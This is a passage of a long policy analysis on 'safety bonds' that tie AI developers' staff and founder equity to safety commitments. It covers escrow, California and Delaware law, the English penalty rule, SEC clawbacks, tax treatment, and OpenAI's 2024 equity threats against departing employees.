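Under an ordinary award, the 30,000 vested shares would already be in her brokerage account. A safety condition that outlasts vesting could instead require an escrow agent to hold each share for two years after it vests. In month 30 the agent would hold the 24,000 shares that vested in months 7 to 30, and would have delivered the other 6,000 to her. Once it received the arbitrator's decision, it could transfer the 24,000 without her cooperation. This takes more work than cancelling units because she owns the shares, subject to the escrow terms. A court might also order the agent to wait while she challenges the decision, but she couldn't sell the shares during that time.

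The 6,000 delivered shares are the hardest to get back. The company has to ask for them, sue if she refuses, prove the breach and then collect from whatever she still owns. If she has sold them, the agreement also has to specify what she owes instead. The awards described in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (Seitz, 2024) required employees of LKQ, a car-parts company, to hand over the proceeds of the sale. Under that term, an engineer who sold 6,000 shares at $100 owes $600,000, regardless of the current share price. That is twice the cost of replacing the shares if they now trade at $50, and half the cost if they trade at $200.

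Companies often discover breaches late, and the employee's shares keep vesting in the meantime. The table shows how much of her grant would be left depending on when the company discovered the month-30 breach.

| Month of discovery | Unvested | Vested, in escrow | Delivered | Forfeitable without a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 88% |
| 38 | 10,000 | 24,000 | 14,000 | 71% |
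| 48 | 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 50% |
| 60 | 0 | 12,000 | 36,000 | 25% |
| 72 | 0 | 0 | 48,000 | 0% |

Without the escrow, the company could cancel only 10,000 units if it took eight months to find the breach, and none if it took eighteen. To slow the loss of cancellable units, the agreement could freeze both vesting and deliveries once the arbitrator accepts that a complaint is serious.

An escrow of this kind would also continue after an employee leaves. Her shares should be at risk only for decisions made while she worked there. Otherwise she would bear the risk of choices she can't influence, and the company would have the kind of leverage over former staff that OpenAI was criticized for in 2024.

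Start-up founders usually agree to vest their own shares over about four years too. Anthropic's co-founders started the company in 2021, so on a typical schedule their original shares would have vested by 2025. By the time a developer is big enough for a safety bond to matter, its founders may have few unvested shares left to forfeit. Recovering delivered shares from a billionaire could take years of litigation, which leaves escrow as the only practical stage for founders.

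### What competition for staff leaves to forfeit

Employers have been dropping the vesting cliff to attract staff. Under the usual terms, according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025), a new employee waits a year for the first 25% of her shares. OpenAI's decision to end its cliff became public when the Wall Street Journal reported it on 13 December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff the week before, and that Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer.

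The engineer's grant has no cliff, so after eleven months she would have 37,000 unvested units. With a one-year cliff, all 48,000 would still be unvested. From month 12, the number of unvested units is the same either way. Removing the cliff therefore mostly affects people in their first year, few of whom decide whether to release a model.

Escrow makes the difference last somewhat longer. With a cliff, her first 12,000 shares would all have vested in month 12 and stayed in escrow until month 36. A breach in month 30 would then have put the whole grant at risk, rather than 88% of it.

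A shorter vesting schedule would matter far more than the loss of the cliff. If rivals pushed the company into vesting the grant over two years, she would have no unvested units in month 30. The escrow agent would still hold 36,000 shares, three quarters of the grant, so the bond would depend almost entirely on the escrow.

But the same competition makes it hard to ask for escrow. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) presents the end of OpenAI's six-month wait as part of that competition. A two-year wait after vesting is a much bigger demand, and a recruit can compare it with an offer from a company that delivers shares from the first month. Walker doubts that start-ups generally will copy OpenAI, though companies bidding for the same few researchers may feel they have to. The cost of competing with such offers is another reason to ask for escrow only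 from people who approve tests and releases.

### California wage law

Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California's Labor Code requires employers to pay earned wages promptly when someone leaves. Section 221 forbids an employer to take back wages it has paid, and section 219 bars attempts to evade such protections, as Seyfarth's *California Supreme Court Upholds IRC §83 Restricted Stock Plans* (2009) explains. A company that cancels an employee's stock therefore needs to show that the employee had not yet earned it.

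*Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (Moreno, 2009) concerned a plan that let Citigroup employees take part of their annual pay as restricted shares at a reduced price instead of cash. Employees who resigned or were dismissed for cause before the shares vested lost both the shares and the cash they had given up for them. Schachter resigned before the two-year vesting period ended and sued, arguing that the company had kept his wages.

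The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that pay beyond legal minimums, such as the minimum wage, is mostly a matter of contract. Schachter had agreed to take part of his pay in shares that he would earn only by staying until they vested. He left before then, so Citigroup owed him no earned wages. The plan did return the amount used to buy the shares to employees dismissed without cause before vesting, according to Littler, an employment law firm.

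This suggests making safety a condition of earning the shares from the start. The engineer's award could say that units vest only if she is still employed and has not approved a release in breach of the testing rules. The two-year escrow is harder to defend legally, because the company would be taking back shares it had already called vested. The company could avoid this problem by having the shares vest when the escrow ends, but recruits would then see a six-year vesting schedule and judge the offer on that basis.

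*Schachter* gives less support to a penalty that falls on every employee. Schachter lost his shares because he chose to resign, whereas an employee might lose hers because a manager skipped a test she had never heard of. California courts have long objected to employers docking pay for business losses the worker did not cause. Taking back shares already delivered is riskier still, because it closely resembles making the employee return wages. Sending the shares to a victims' fund might reduce that risk, because section 221 concerns what the employer receives, but a court could treat the fund as a way around the rule.

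### Delaware's view of forfeiture as a choice

Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, and they often choose Delaware law to govern their stock awards. Delaware courts have recently become much more willing to enforce forfeiture. The leading cases concern people who left to join a competitor, so they apply to a safety breach only by analogy, but their reasoning extends beyond those facts.

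In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, partners who left the financial firm and competed with it lost payments they had not yet received. A lower court called this an unreasonable restraint of trade. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Limited Partnership Agreement* (2024) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 2024, holding that the provision was a condition the partners had to meet to be paid, not a ban on competing or a clause fixing damages. A damages clause applies when someone breaks a contract, and courts check that its amount is reasonable, whereas a payment never falls due if its condition isn't met.

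*LKQ* tested how far this went. Robert Rutledge, a plant manager in Florida on a salary of $109,000, was among the roughly 2% of LKQ's workforce who received restricted stock units. Under the terms of his awards, he would forfeit the units, the shares and any sale proceeds if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He left for a competitor in 2021, and LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the shares had long since vested and he had sold them. A federal appeals court was unsure how Delaware law applied, so it referred the question to the Delaware Supreme Court.

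Seitz, the chief justice, answered that *Cantor Fitzgerald* was not confined to partnerships. Rutledge remained free to work for whomever he liked, so the term did not deprive the public of his services as a ban would have done. He could weigh the cost of joining a competitor, and the courts should hold him to his choice. If they did not enforce such terms, companies would offer employees fewer benefits. Seitz thought it made no difference that LKQ wanted back something Rutledge had already received. He relied partly on an earlier case in which a vice-president at the insurer W. R. Berkley had to return more than $200,000 of stock benefits, which the trial judge described as "returning a supplemental benefit for breaching the terms of a bargain".

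The court left open an exception for a clawback that lasts so long, and causes such hardship, that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. A court might have to review such a clawback for reasonableness. Ogletree Deakins, another employment law firm, reports that the appeals court sent Rutledge's case back for a decision on whether he broke the agreement, without asking whether the agreement was reasonable.

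Some company agreements also provide for forfeiture of vested equity for reasons closer to misconduct. Fisher Phillips' *Employers Get a Win on Enforceability of Equity-Linked Restrictive Covenants in Delaware* describes a dispute in which a company dismissed an executive for cause after discovering he had set up a competing business. The dismissal automatically cancelled both his vested and unvested units.

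For a safety bond, the main lesson is to write the commitment as a condition of keeping the shares. The reasoning in *LKQ* applies quite well to an engineer who approves an untested release, since she could have refused. It doesn't apply at all to a junior colleague who loses shares over the same release, because she made no choice about it.

LKQ gave Rutledge his shares on conditions, but a founder who pledges shares she already owns may get nothing in return. That could make her pledge unenforceable, because American courts generally don't enforce a promise unless the other side gives something for it. If several founders make their pledges in exchange for one another's, each has given something. A completed transfer into a trust should also avoid the problem, because it doesn't depend on a promise.

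Choosing Delaware law may not be enough for staff in California, because a state statute lets employees who live and work there avoid a clause that applies another state's law, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it. A company that wants Delaware's rules for its most senior pledgors should therefore pay for each of them to have a lawyer in the negotiation.

### The English rule against penalties

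English courts refuse to enforce penalties, a rule that began with a device rather like a safety bond. Neuberger and Sumption (2015), in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi*, trace it to the sixteenth century, when people secured promises with bonds under seal. A signer who broke his promise owed a large sum, and the holder could sue for all of it without proving any loss. Chancery, the court that softened harsh results of the ordinary law, treated such a bond as mere security and limited the holder to actual damages, interest and costs. The common law courts later refused to enforce penalties at all, leaving the injured party to claim ordinary damages. That rule would defeat a safety bond, because a victims' fund could hardly prove a loss from a skipped test.

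Talal El Makdessi built the largest advertising group in the Middle East. In 2008 he and a partner sold 47.4% of it to Cavendish, part of the advertising company WPP, for up to $147.5 million, including $65.5 million in the first two payments. Both sellers promised not to compete. A seller who broke that promise would lose the remaining payments, and Cavendish could buy the rest of his shares at a price that excluded goodwill, the value of the firm's reputation and client relationships.

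Makdessi later admitted that he had kept helping a competitor. He stood to lose up to $44.2 million in payments and had to sell his remaining 21.5% at a price based on net assets. At the time of the original sale, the group's net assets were worth about $70 million, while the maximum price implied that the whole business was worth more than $300 million. On those figures, his remaining stake would have fetched about $15 million instead of $65 million. The company had settled its own claim against him for $500,000.

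The Court of Appeal struck down both terms as penalties, but the Supreme Court upheld them. The judges said a term is a penalty if it punishes a breach of contract "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. That interest can go beyond compensation. Cavendish was paying mainly for goodwill, which depended on Makdessi's loyalty, and the value of that loyalty could not be calculated as damages. A term is not a penalty just because it is meant to deter a breach, but a desire merely to punish is not a legitimate interest. The judges also gave weight to the six months of negotiation, with experienced lawyers on both sides.

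Much of this reasoning could apply to a safety bond. The harm from a dangerous model is even harder to price than a founder's loyalty, and society has an obviously legitimate interest in preventing it. But the legal test concerns the interest of the party that enforces the promise. A public safety body could easily show an interest in whether a company finishes its safety tests. A charity whose only connection with the company is that it would receive the shares might find this harder, since it gains nothing when the company behaves well. A bond governed by English law would therefore work better if a safety body enforced it and directed the shares to the victims' fund.

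The test of proportion also favours a scale of forfeitures. Under a 1915 English case, a sum is suspect if it is the same for trivial and serious breaches, and taking $2 billion for a late report would be open to that objection. Judges also cannot reduce a penalty to a fair amount. Neuberger and Sumption rejected a 1988 decision, about shares in a football club, in which the court had tried to enforce a penalty in part. It would be sensible to give each grade of breach its own clause, so that an excessive penalty for a minor breach would not endanger the other clauses.

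The rule against penalties applies only when someone breaks a contractual duty, so careful drafting can avoid it. If a founder promises that the company will run the tests and agrees to forfeit shares if it doesn't, the forfeiture may be a penalty. If she makes no such promise, and the contract says only that she transfers the shares whenever the company releases an untested model, she breaches nothing by the release and the rule doesn't apply. However, the secured party then has no promise that it can ask a court to enforce by stopping the release. Judges also look at the substance of an agreement and not just its wording, so they may apply the rule anyway.

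*Makdessi* upheld two clauses that adjusted the price of a business Cavendish was buying, a justification that a safety bond would lack. Makdessi still received something for his remaining shares, whereas a founder who forfeits hers receives nothing. Neuberger and Sumption said that a duty to transfer assets for nothing can be a penalty, as can the loss of a deposit paid as security. They mention a Jamaican land sale in which the court struck down a 25% deposit because 10% was customary, and safety bonds have no customary amount.

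Among frontier developers, English law matters most for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. American courts have their own rule against penalties, so it would be worth keeping the forfeiture proportionate in a Delaware bond too, especially if a judge did not accept that the forfeiture was merely a condition.

### The clawback rule for listed companies

The cases above concern what companies may agree with their staff, but Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, requires companies to recover some pay. Congress ordered the rule after the 2008 financial crisis. Listed companies had to adopt a recovery policy by 1 December 2023, according to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation*. Anthropic has been subject to the rule since its listing.

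The SEC's compensation recovery rule applies when a company has to correct its published accounts, which is called an accounting restatement. The company must then recover any pay that current and former executive officers received beyond what the corrected figures would have given them. The recovery covers the three financial years before the date on which the company had to restate, whether or not the executive was at fault (Mayer Brown, 2022). The rule covers small corrections as well as large ones (National Law Review, *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule*, 2026).

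Suppose an executive received 100,000 shares because revenue appeared to reach a target, but would have earned only 70,000 on the corrected figures. The company has to recover the other 30,000. If she had instead approved an untested model, the revenue figure would still be right and the company would recover nothing under the rule. The rule also covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it excludes shares that vest with time alone. It would therefore apply to almost none of the wealth of Anthropic's co-founders, who got their original stakes by starting the company.

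The rule is still a useful model for a bond because it shows that listed companies can operate under a fixed look-back period and with recovery that doesn't require proof of fault. It also prohibits companies from compensating executives for what they lose, and a safety bond needs the same prohibition.

Changes since 2025 have concerned disclosure more than recovery. Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) lists clawback requirements among the subjects the SEC considered revisiting at a June 2025 meeting. The SEC's proposal of 13 November 2026, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would change what companies must disclose about clawbacks, but it does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules to amend. The proposal is not final. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), if the SEC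 adopted it in 2027, companies could first use the new disclosure rules in 2028 and would have to use them in 2029.

The proposal would also require most companies to publish detailed pay figures only for the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of the five or more executives they cover now. Outsiders would then find it harder to see whether a company had replaced another executive's forfeited shares with a new grant. The bond agreement should therefore require the company to report such grants to the arbitrator.

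### Tax on shares that may be lost

Under section 83 of the US tax code, someone who receives shares for her work owes income tax on them when she can first transfer them freely or when they no longer carry a "substantial risk of forfeiture", whichever comes first. For most awards, this happens at vesting. She owes tax on the shares' value at that time, minus anything she paid for them.

Suppose the engineer had received 48,000 actual shares instead of units when each share was worth $10, and the price then rose quickly to $100. Every month, 1,000 shares vest and give her $100,000 of taxable income. At the top federal income tax rate of 37%, she owes $37,000.

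She could instead elect under section 83(b), within 30 days of receiving the shares, to pay tax on their value at that time. She would owe $177,600 on $480,000 straight away, and any later rise would count as a capital gain, which is usually taxed at a lower rate when she sells. If she then forfeited her 18,000 unvested shares in month 30, she would already have paid $66,600 of tax on them, compared with nothing if she had not made the election. For that loss, she could deduct only any money she had paid for the shares themselves. Start-up founders commonly make the election because their shares are worth almost nothing at the beginning.

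A safety condition that continues after vesting probably would not postpone the tax. Under Treasury regulations, a risk of forfeiture normally has to come from a requirement to keep working or a condition related to the purpose of the award. The chance of losing the shares must also be substantial. A company that says it will keep its safety commitments can't easily argue that a breach is likely. The engineer could owe $888,000 by month 30 on the 24,000 shares in escrow, without being able to sell any of them.

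Companies often cover such tax bills by withholding some of the vesting shares and paying the tax themselves. If the company withheld 40% for federal and state tax, the agent would hold only 14,400 shares in month 30, so the safety condition would put far fewer shares at stake than were granted.

If the company used restricted stock units, which do not qualify for the early election, it could delay delivery of the shares for two years instead of putting them into escrow. Income tax on units is generally not due until delivery, so all 24,000 would remain at stake. But until delivery she would have only the company's promise, and there would be no independent agent to carry out a forfeiture. Strict rules on deferred pay would also require the company to fix the delivery date in advance.

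If she loses shares on which she has already paid tax, section 1341 may help. It covers people who have to give back more than $3,000 of income that they had reported in an earlier year, provided that the law allows a deduction for the repayment. Her tax for the current year is then the lower of two amounts:

- the tax she would owe after deducting the repayment from this year's income
- the tax she would owe without that deduction, minus the extra tax that the income had cost her in the earlier year

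Suppose she has to repay $600,000 from the sale of her 6,000 delivered shares, on which she had paid $222,000 in tax. If she has only $200,000 of income in the year of repayment, a deduction would save her about $40,000 at most. Under the second calculation, she would recover the full $222,000.

She could not count on this relief. It is for people who appeared to have an unrestricted right to the income and later turned out not to have one. Courts have refused it when the duty to repay came from an agreement made after the payment, which is another reason to put the safety condition in the original award. They have also refused it to people who obtained the money by fraud, so an engineer who hid the skipped test might get no relief. Relief is more doubtful for shares in escrow, because her right to them was restricted from the start and they would go to a victims' fund, not back to her employer.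 Her loss might count as a capital loss, which she could deduct only from capital gains and up to $3,000 a year of other income.

Whether she can recover the tax affects how much a bond deters. If she forfeits $2.4 million of escrowed shares and recovers the $888,000 of tax, she is about $1.5 million worse off. If she can't recover it, she loses the full $2.4 million. Executives who lose pay under Rule 10D-1 face the same uncertainty, because the company has to recover the pre-tax amount.

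Most founders, by contrast, have paid hardly any tax on their shares and would have none to reclaim. Depositing shares that a founder already owns outright should not create a tax bill, because the Internal Revenue Service ruled in 2007 that adding a new forfeiture condition to vested shares does not count as a new award. If a founder forfeits 24 million shares worth $2 billion, she also avoids the tax she would have paid on selling them. At a combined federal and California rate of about 37%, she loses about $1.26 billion after tax. The fraction of her wealth at stake stays the same, because her other shares would be taxed similarly when sold.

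Tax is also a reason to pledge a number of shares rather than a sum of money. If a founder owes the victims' fund $2 billion and pays in shares, the law generally treats her as having sold them for $2 billion, and she could owe about $740 million in tax on top of losing them. If the agreement instead requires her to forfeit 24 million shares, there is probably no sale to tax.

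## OpenAI's threat to departing employees' equity in 2024

From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI's paperwork allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who left without signing a release. By 2024 the release included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. No other frontier developer is known to have come as close to making vested equity depend on conduct, although OpenAI used the threat to keep former employees from criticizing it rather than to promote safety.

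The equity consisted of profit participation units, which employees held through a holding company called Aestas. Many earned more in units than in salary. Employees could sell the units only in tender offers that OpenAI ran.

### The exit papers

In mid-May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. Together they had led the company's research on controlling very capable AI systems. Leike first announced his departure with only the words "I resigned". On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), an article on the news site Vox, offered an explanation for why former staff said so little. OpenAI's exit agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

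Piper published many of the documents in a second Vox report on 22 May. The papers employees signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. That term usually means a promise not to sue over past events, and nobody Piper spoke to had given the requirement much thought. Employees learned what else the release contained only when they resigned.

The exit letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to departing staff repeated the 60-day condition, but the release that came with it expired after seven days. An employee who signed the release got nothing new and only kept the units she had already vested. In exchange, she gave up her legal claims against the company, including whistleblower retaliation claims. She promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she was liable if any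 of them talked. She also promised not to disparage OpenAI, with no end date. If she broke these promises, OpenAI could take back the units and charge her for its legal costs.

Some employees asked for more time to find a lawyer. An OpenAI representative told one of them that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". After another employee hired a lawyer and declined the first agreement, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units but might never have been able to sell them.

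OpenAI based these threats on the holding company's own rules. The agreement governing Aestas, LLC (2023), dated 10 April 2023, gave the company four powers over vested units:

| Power | When OpenAI could use it | Result for the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel for not signing | No release within 60 days of leaving | Units fall to zero, and she repays past distributions |
| Cancel after removal | OpenAI decides in good faith that her membership would seriously harm its interests, or has "cause" | Units fall to zero, and she repays distributions made since the conduct in question |
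| Buy out | At any time after she leaves | Cash at "fair market value" |
| Control tender offers | At every tender offer | OpenAI decides who may sell, how much and at what price |

Piper's second report described the power to cancel units after removing a holder as covering any employee OpenAI dismissed. The provision was slightly narrower, because dismissal alone was not a ground for cancelling vested units. But OpenAI decided whether a holder's membership harmed its interests, so the difference might not have protected anyone.

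Former employees worried about OpenAI's buyout power even though holders would receive a fair price. Each time they received units, they had told the tax authorities that the fair market value was $0, and they asked whether OpenAI could buy them out at that price. The company replied that it had never required anyone to sell for nothing.

### What the executives knew

After Piper's first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

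Altman apologised the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never clawed any back. He admitted the exit documents had contained a clause about cancelling equity and said he hadn't known about it but should have.

Four days later, Piper's second report made that harder to believe. Business Insider pointed out that Altman had signed the April 2023 agreement, and Gizmodo noted that other senior executives had signed documents containing the threat. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had signed the exit letter. The release named Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as its signatory. Kwon told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

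This evidence counts more against Kwon and Yoon than against Altman. The exit letter is short and states the condition in one sentence, so it is hard to see how anyone could have signed it without noticing. The clause in the agreement Altman signed is on page 51, and chief executives often sign long legal documents without reading them, so his signature shows only that he could have known about it. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman had to answer claims that he was a habitual liar, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). Those claims may make his denial less persuasive, but they don't show whether he had read the clause.

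Altman also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. This claim has held up better, since no former employee is known to have shown otherwise. But an employee given a week to sign the exit agreement could not have known whether OpenAI would carry out its threat.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May, six days after Piper's first report. In a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit papers. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from those papers and released former staff from it unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

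At first it was unclear how many people this had freed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that the company had kept hundreds of former employees from criticising it and noted how few had publicly confirmed their release. Some may have stayed quiet because of the secrecy clause. Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, received an email that freed him to criticise OpenAI, but he read it as still barring him from mentioning the earlier ban, so he asked for permission to do so and got it. Piper later said that around half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the reversal had all been released, which suggests that OpenAI freed most people.

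The message left OpenAI in control of equity sales. In June, CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers the company had let current employees sell up to $10 million of units but former employees only $2 million. OpenAI said it expected to keep offering everyone the same price, but this did not answer a former employee's question about whether it might exclude people from sales. Later that month, after more bad publicity, it promised current and former staff the same limits.

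### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had nearly $2 million in vested equity. He estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

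He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the money. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical and would not sign, and the company did not contest his decision. He believed he had given up the money, and Piper's first report described it as lost. But even if he had left on 1 April, the 60 days would have run until 31 May, and OpenAI withdrew the threat before then, on 23 May. He kept his units, which were probably never cancelled. This fits Altman's statement that nobody had lost any.

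Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth, because he believed that signing was wrong. His refusal is some evidence for the earlier worry that a bond would do little to deter a founder who thought a breach was right.

### Complaints and new laws

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked companies not to punish risk-related criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit", a phrase broad enough to cover exclusion from tender offers. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal acts.

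In July, lawyers for a group of anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's employment and exit agreements. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations, and the agency pays some whistleblowers a share of the fines it collects. The OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company made staff give up such payments and get the company's consent before disclosing information to the authorities.

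The 2024 release supports the first complaint better than the second. It waived the employee's right to money from OpenAI for taking part in an agency's investigation and required her to renounce "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on her behalf. It also barred her from disclosing confidential information without the chief operating officer's written consent, but it stated twice that she could communicate with government agencies. Someone afraid of losing her equity might not have relied on that. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to report and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not appear to have publicly penalized OpenAI.

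Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report security flaws in AI systems, violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were still urging lawmakers to expand the proposals before them. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that senators from both parties were working in September on a separate AI safety bill, prompted largely by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

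California acted sooner, and its frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026. The law bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But it covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

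Neither law would have fully solved Kokotajlo's problem, because both cover reports to officials or within the company, and he wanted to be free to speak to the public. Under both, employees must also show why they were punished. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Dismissal normally cancels unvested equity, so a company that promises never to touch vested equity can still threaten its current staff financially.

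### The revolt of November 2023

Six months before the dispute over exit papers, equity may have had the opposite effect on OpenAI's staff, encouraging them to speak up for their chief executive. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to complete a deal valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, which would have let many employees sell millions of dollars' worth of units. Within hours, Thrive paused the deal and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

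Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Fortune (2023), asked what the point of controlling OpenAI would be if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft. Less than five days after his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the board was leaving.

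Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that most employees preferred a conventional start-up to the cautious nonprofit the board had in mind, partly because the start-up would make their equity worth millions. The timing fits this argument, since Thrive had given staff a direct financial reason to want Altman back. Microsoft publicly promised to match their pay, but a new job there could not easily have replaced a sale that was about to produce cash.

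But the sale cannot explain all the signatures. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so around 400 or more of its employees in November had joined that year. Under the standard schedule in the Aestas agreement, none of them would have had any vested units to sell. Fewer than 70 employees did not sign, so more than 300 of those who signed must have been unable to take part in the sale. They had no payout to lose that month, though they might still have hoped to profit later.

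Fear that the company would collapse was another strong motive for signing. Sutskever had helped remove Altman but signed the letter too, and later testified that he thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. The board had barely explained its decision, which made the decision hard to defend. Colleagues called some hesitant employees and pleaded with them to sign, so the number of signatures probably overstates the support for Altman. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, says OpenAI later questioned him about his team's loyalty before dismissing him. The company said its main reason was that he had leaked information.

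Money probably strengthened the revolt among longer-serving staff but was unlikely to be the only cause. The best test would be whether employees who could have sold more equity were more likely to sign, but nobody has published that breakdown.

### From silence to safety

As far as anyone knows, OpenAI got departing employees to sign without cancelling any units. The threat was enough because refusing to sign risked a large loss and offered no financial gain. An employee with $2 million in units who saw only a 10% chance of losing them would have faced an expected loss of $200,000.

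It is less clear that the threat caused the silence. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture on the morning of 17 May, before the company had freed anyone from its non-disparagement terms. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, had signed the release but said that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to limit criticism, as did researchers' wish to stay on good terms with the companies and be seen as neutral.

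Holding a developer to its safety commitments with a bond would be harder than keeping former employees quiet by threatening their equity. A former employee who criticises OpenAI in public is almost certain to be noticed, but a skipped safety test may stay hidden for years, so deterring it takes a larger pledge. Silence also cost the former employees no money, whereas a pause in training might cost a developer billions. And OpenAI was threatening other people for its own benefit, while a bond has to restrain the company's own leaders. The episode therefore doesn't show whether founders would keep an expensive safety commitment, or how much equity they would have to pledge. It also didn't lead to a court ruling on whether OpenAI could have cancelled the units.

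OpenAI's control over who could sell equity was a useful threat in itself, and it lasted longer than the threat to cancel equity. Under the limits CNBC reported, a current employee with $10 million in units could have sold them all in one tender offer. A former employee would have needed five tender offers, and between them the price could have fallen or OpenAI could have changed who was allowed to sell. A bond agreement should therefore guarantee that a pledgor can sell released shares on the same terms as everyone else. An arbitrator could also temporarily ban sales as a mild penalty for a minor breach, provided that the company had no say in the ban.

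Restrictions on selling do not always keep former employees quiet. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company had listed and a lock-up had ended. The day after he left, he publicly called the leading AI companies overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. Once a company has listed and its lock-ups have ended, it has little control over sales, so a threat to restrict them matters most at private companies.

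OpenAI used its discretion to protect itself. The first page of the Aestas agreement put the mission of safe AI ahead of profit, but the clause on removal allowed cancellation when a member's presence was "materially adverse to the interests of the Company". Staff then invoked the company's powers over equity to obtain promises not to criticise it, and its representatives were still warning people about their equity in the spring of 2024. The wording may have a more innocent explanation, since company lawyers often draft broad powers that nobody plans to use, and OpenAI did let Kokotajlo refuse to make such a promise. Even so, this is good evidence that a neutral arbitrator should decide on forfeiture, and that a bond should state that criticism of the company can never trigger it.

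OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel equity within six days of it becoming public, but for about five years before that, hardly anyone outside the company had known about it. Exposing it took leaked documents, a persistent journalist and at least one employee who was prepared to lose a large sum. A bond's terms should therefore be public from the day the founders sign it.

Public pressure could also defeat a bond that was working properly. If a popular founder were about to forfeit $2 billion, her employees might threaten to resign unless the secured party gave up its claim, much as OpenAI's staff did to get Altman back. To leave them nothing to bargain over, the agreement should require the escrow agent to transfer the shares as soon as the arbitrator's decision is final, and should give nobody the power to waive the forfeiture.

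## What banks and other companies show about pay at risk

OpenAI used its employees' equity to protect itself. Banks put pay at risk mainly to protect depositors and taxpayers, as regulators have demanded since the 2008 financial crisis. A banker who takes a reckless risk can lose a bonus she has already been awarded, much as a founder could lose equity under a safety bond. But several economists who wanted bankers' pay at risk thought stock was the wrong form for it.

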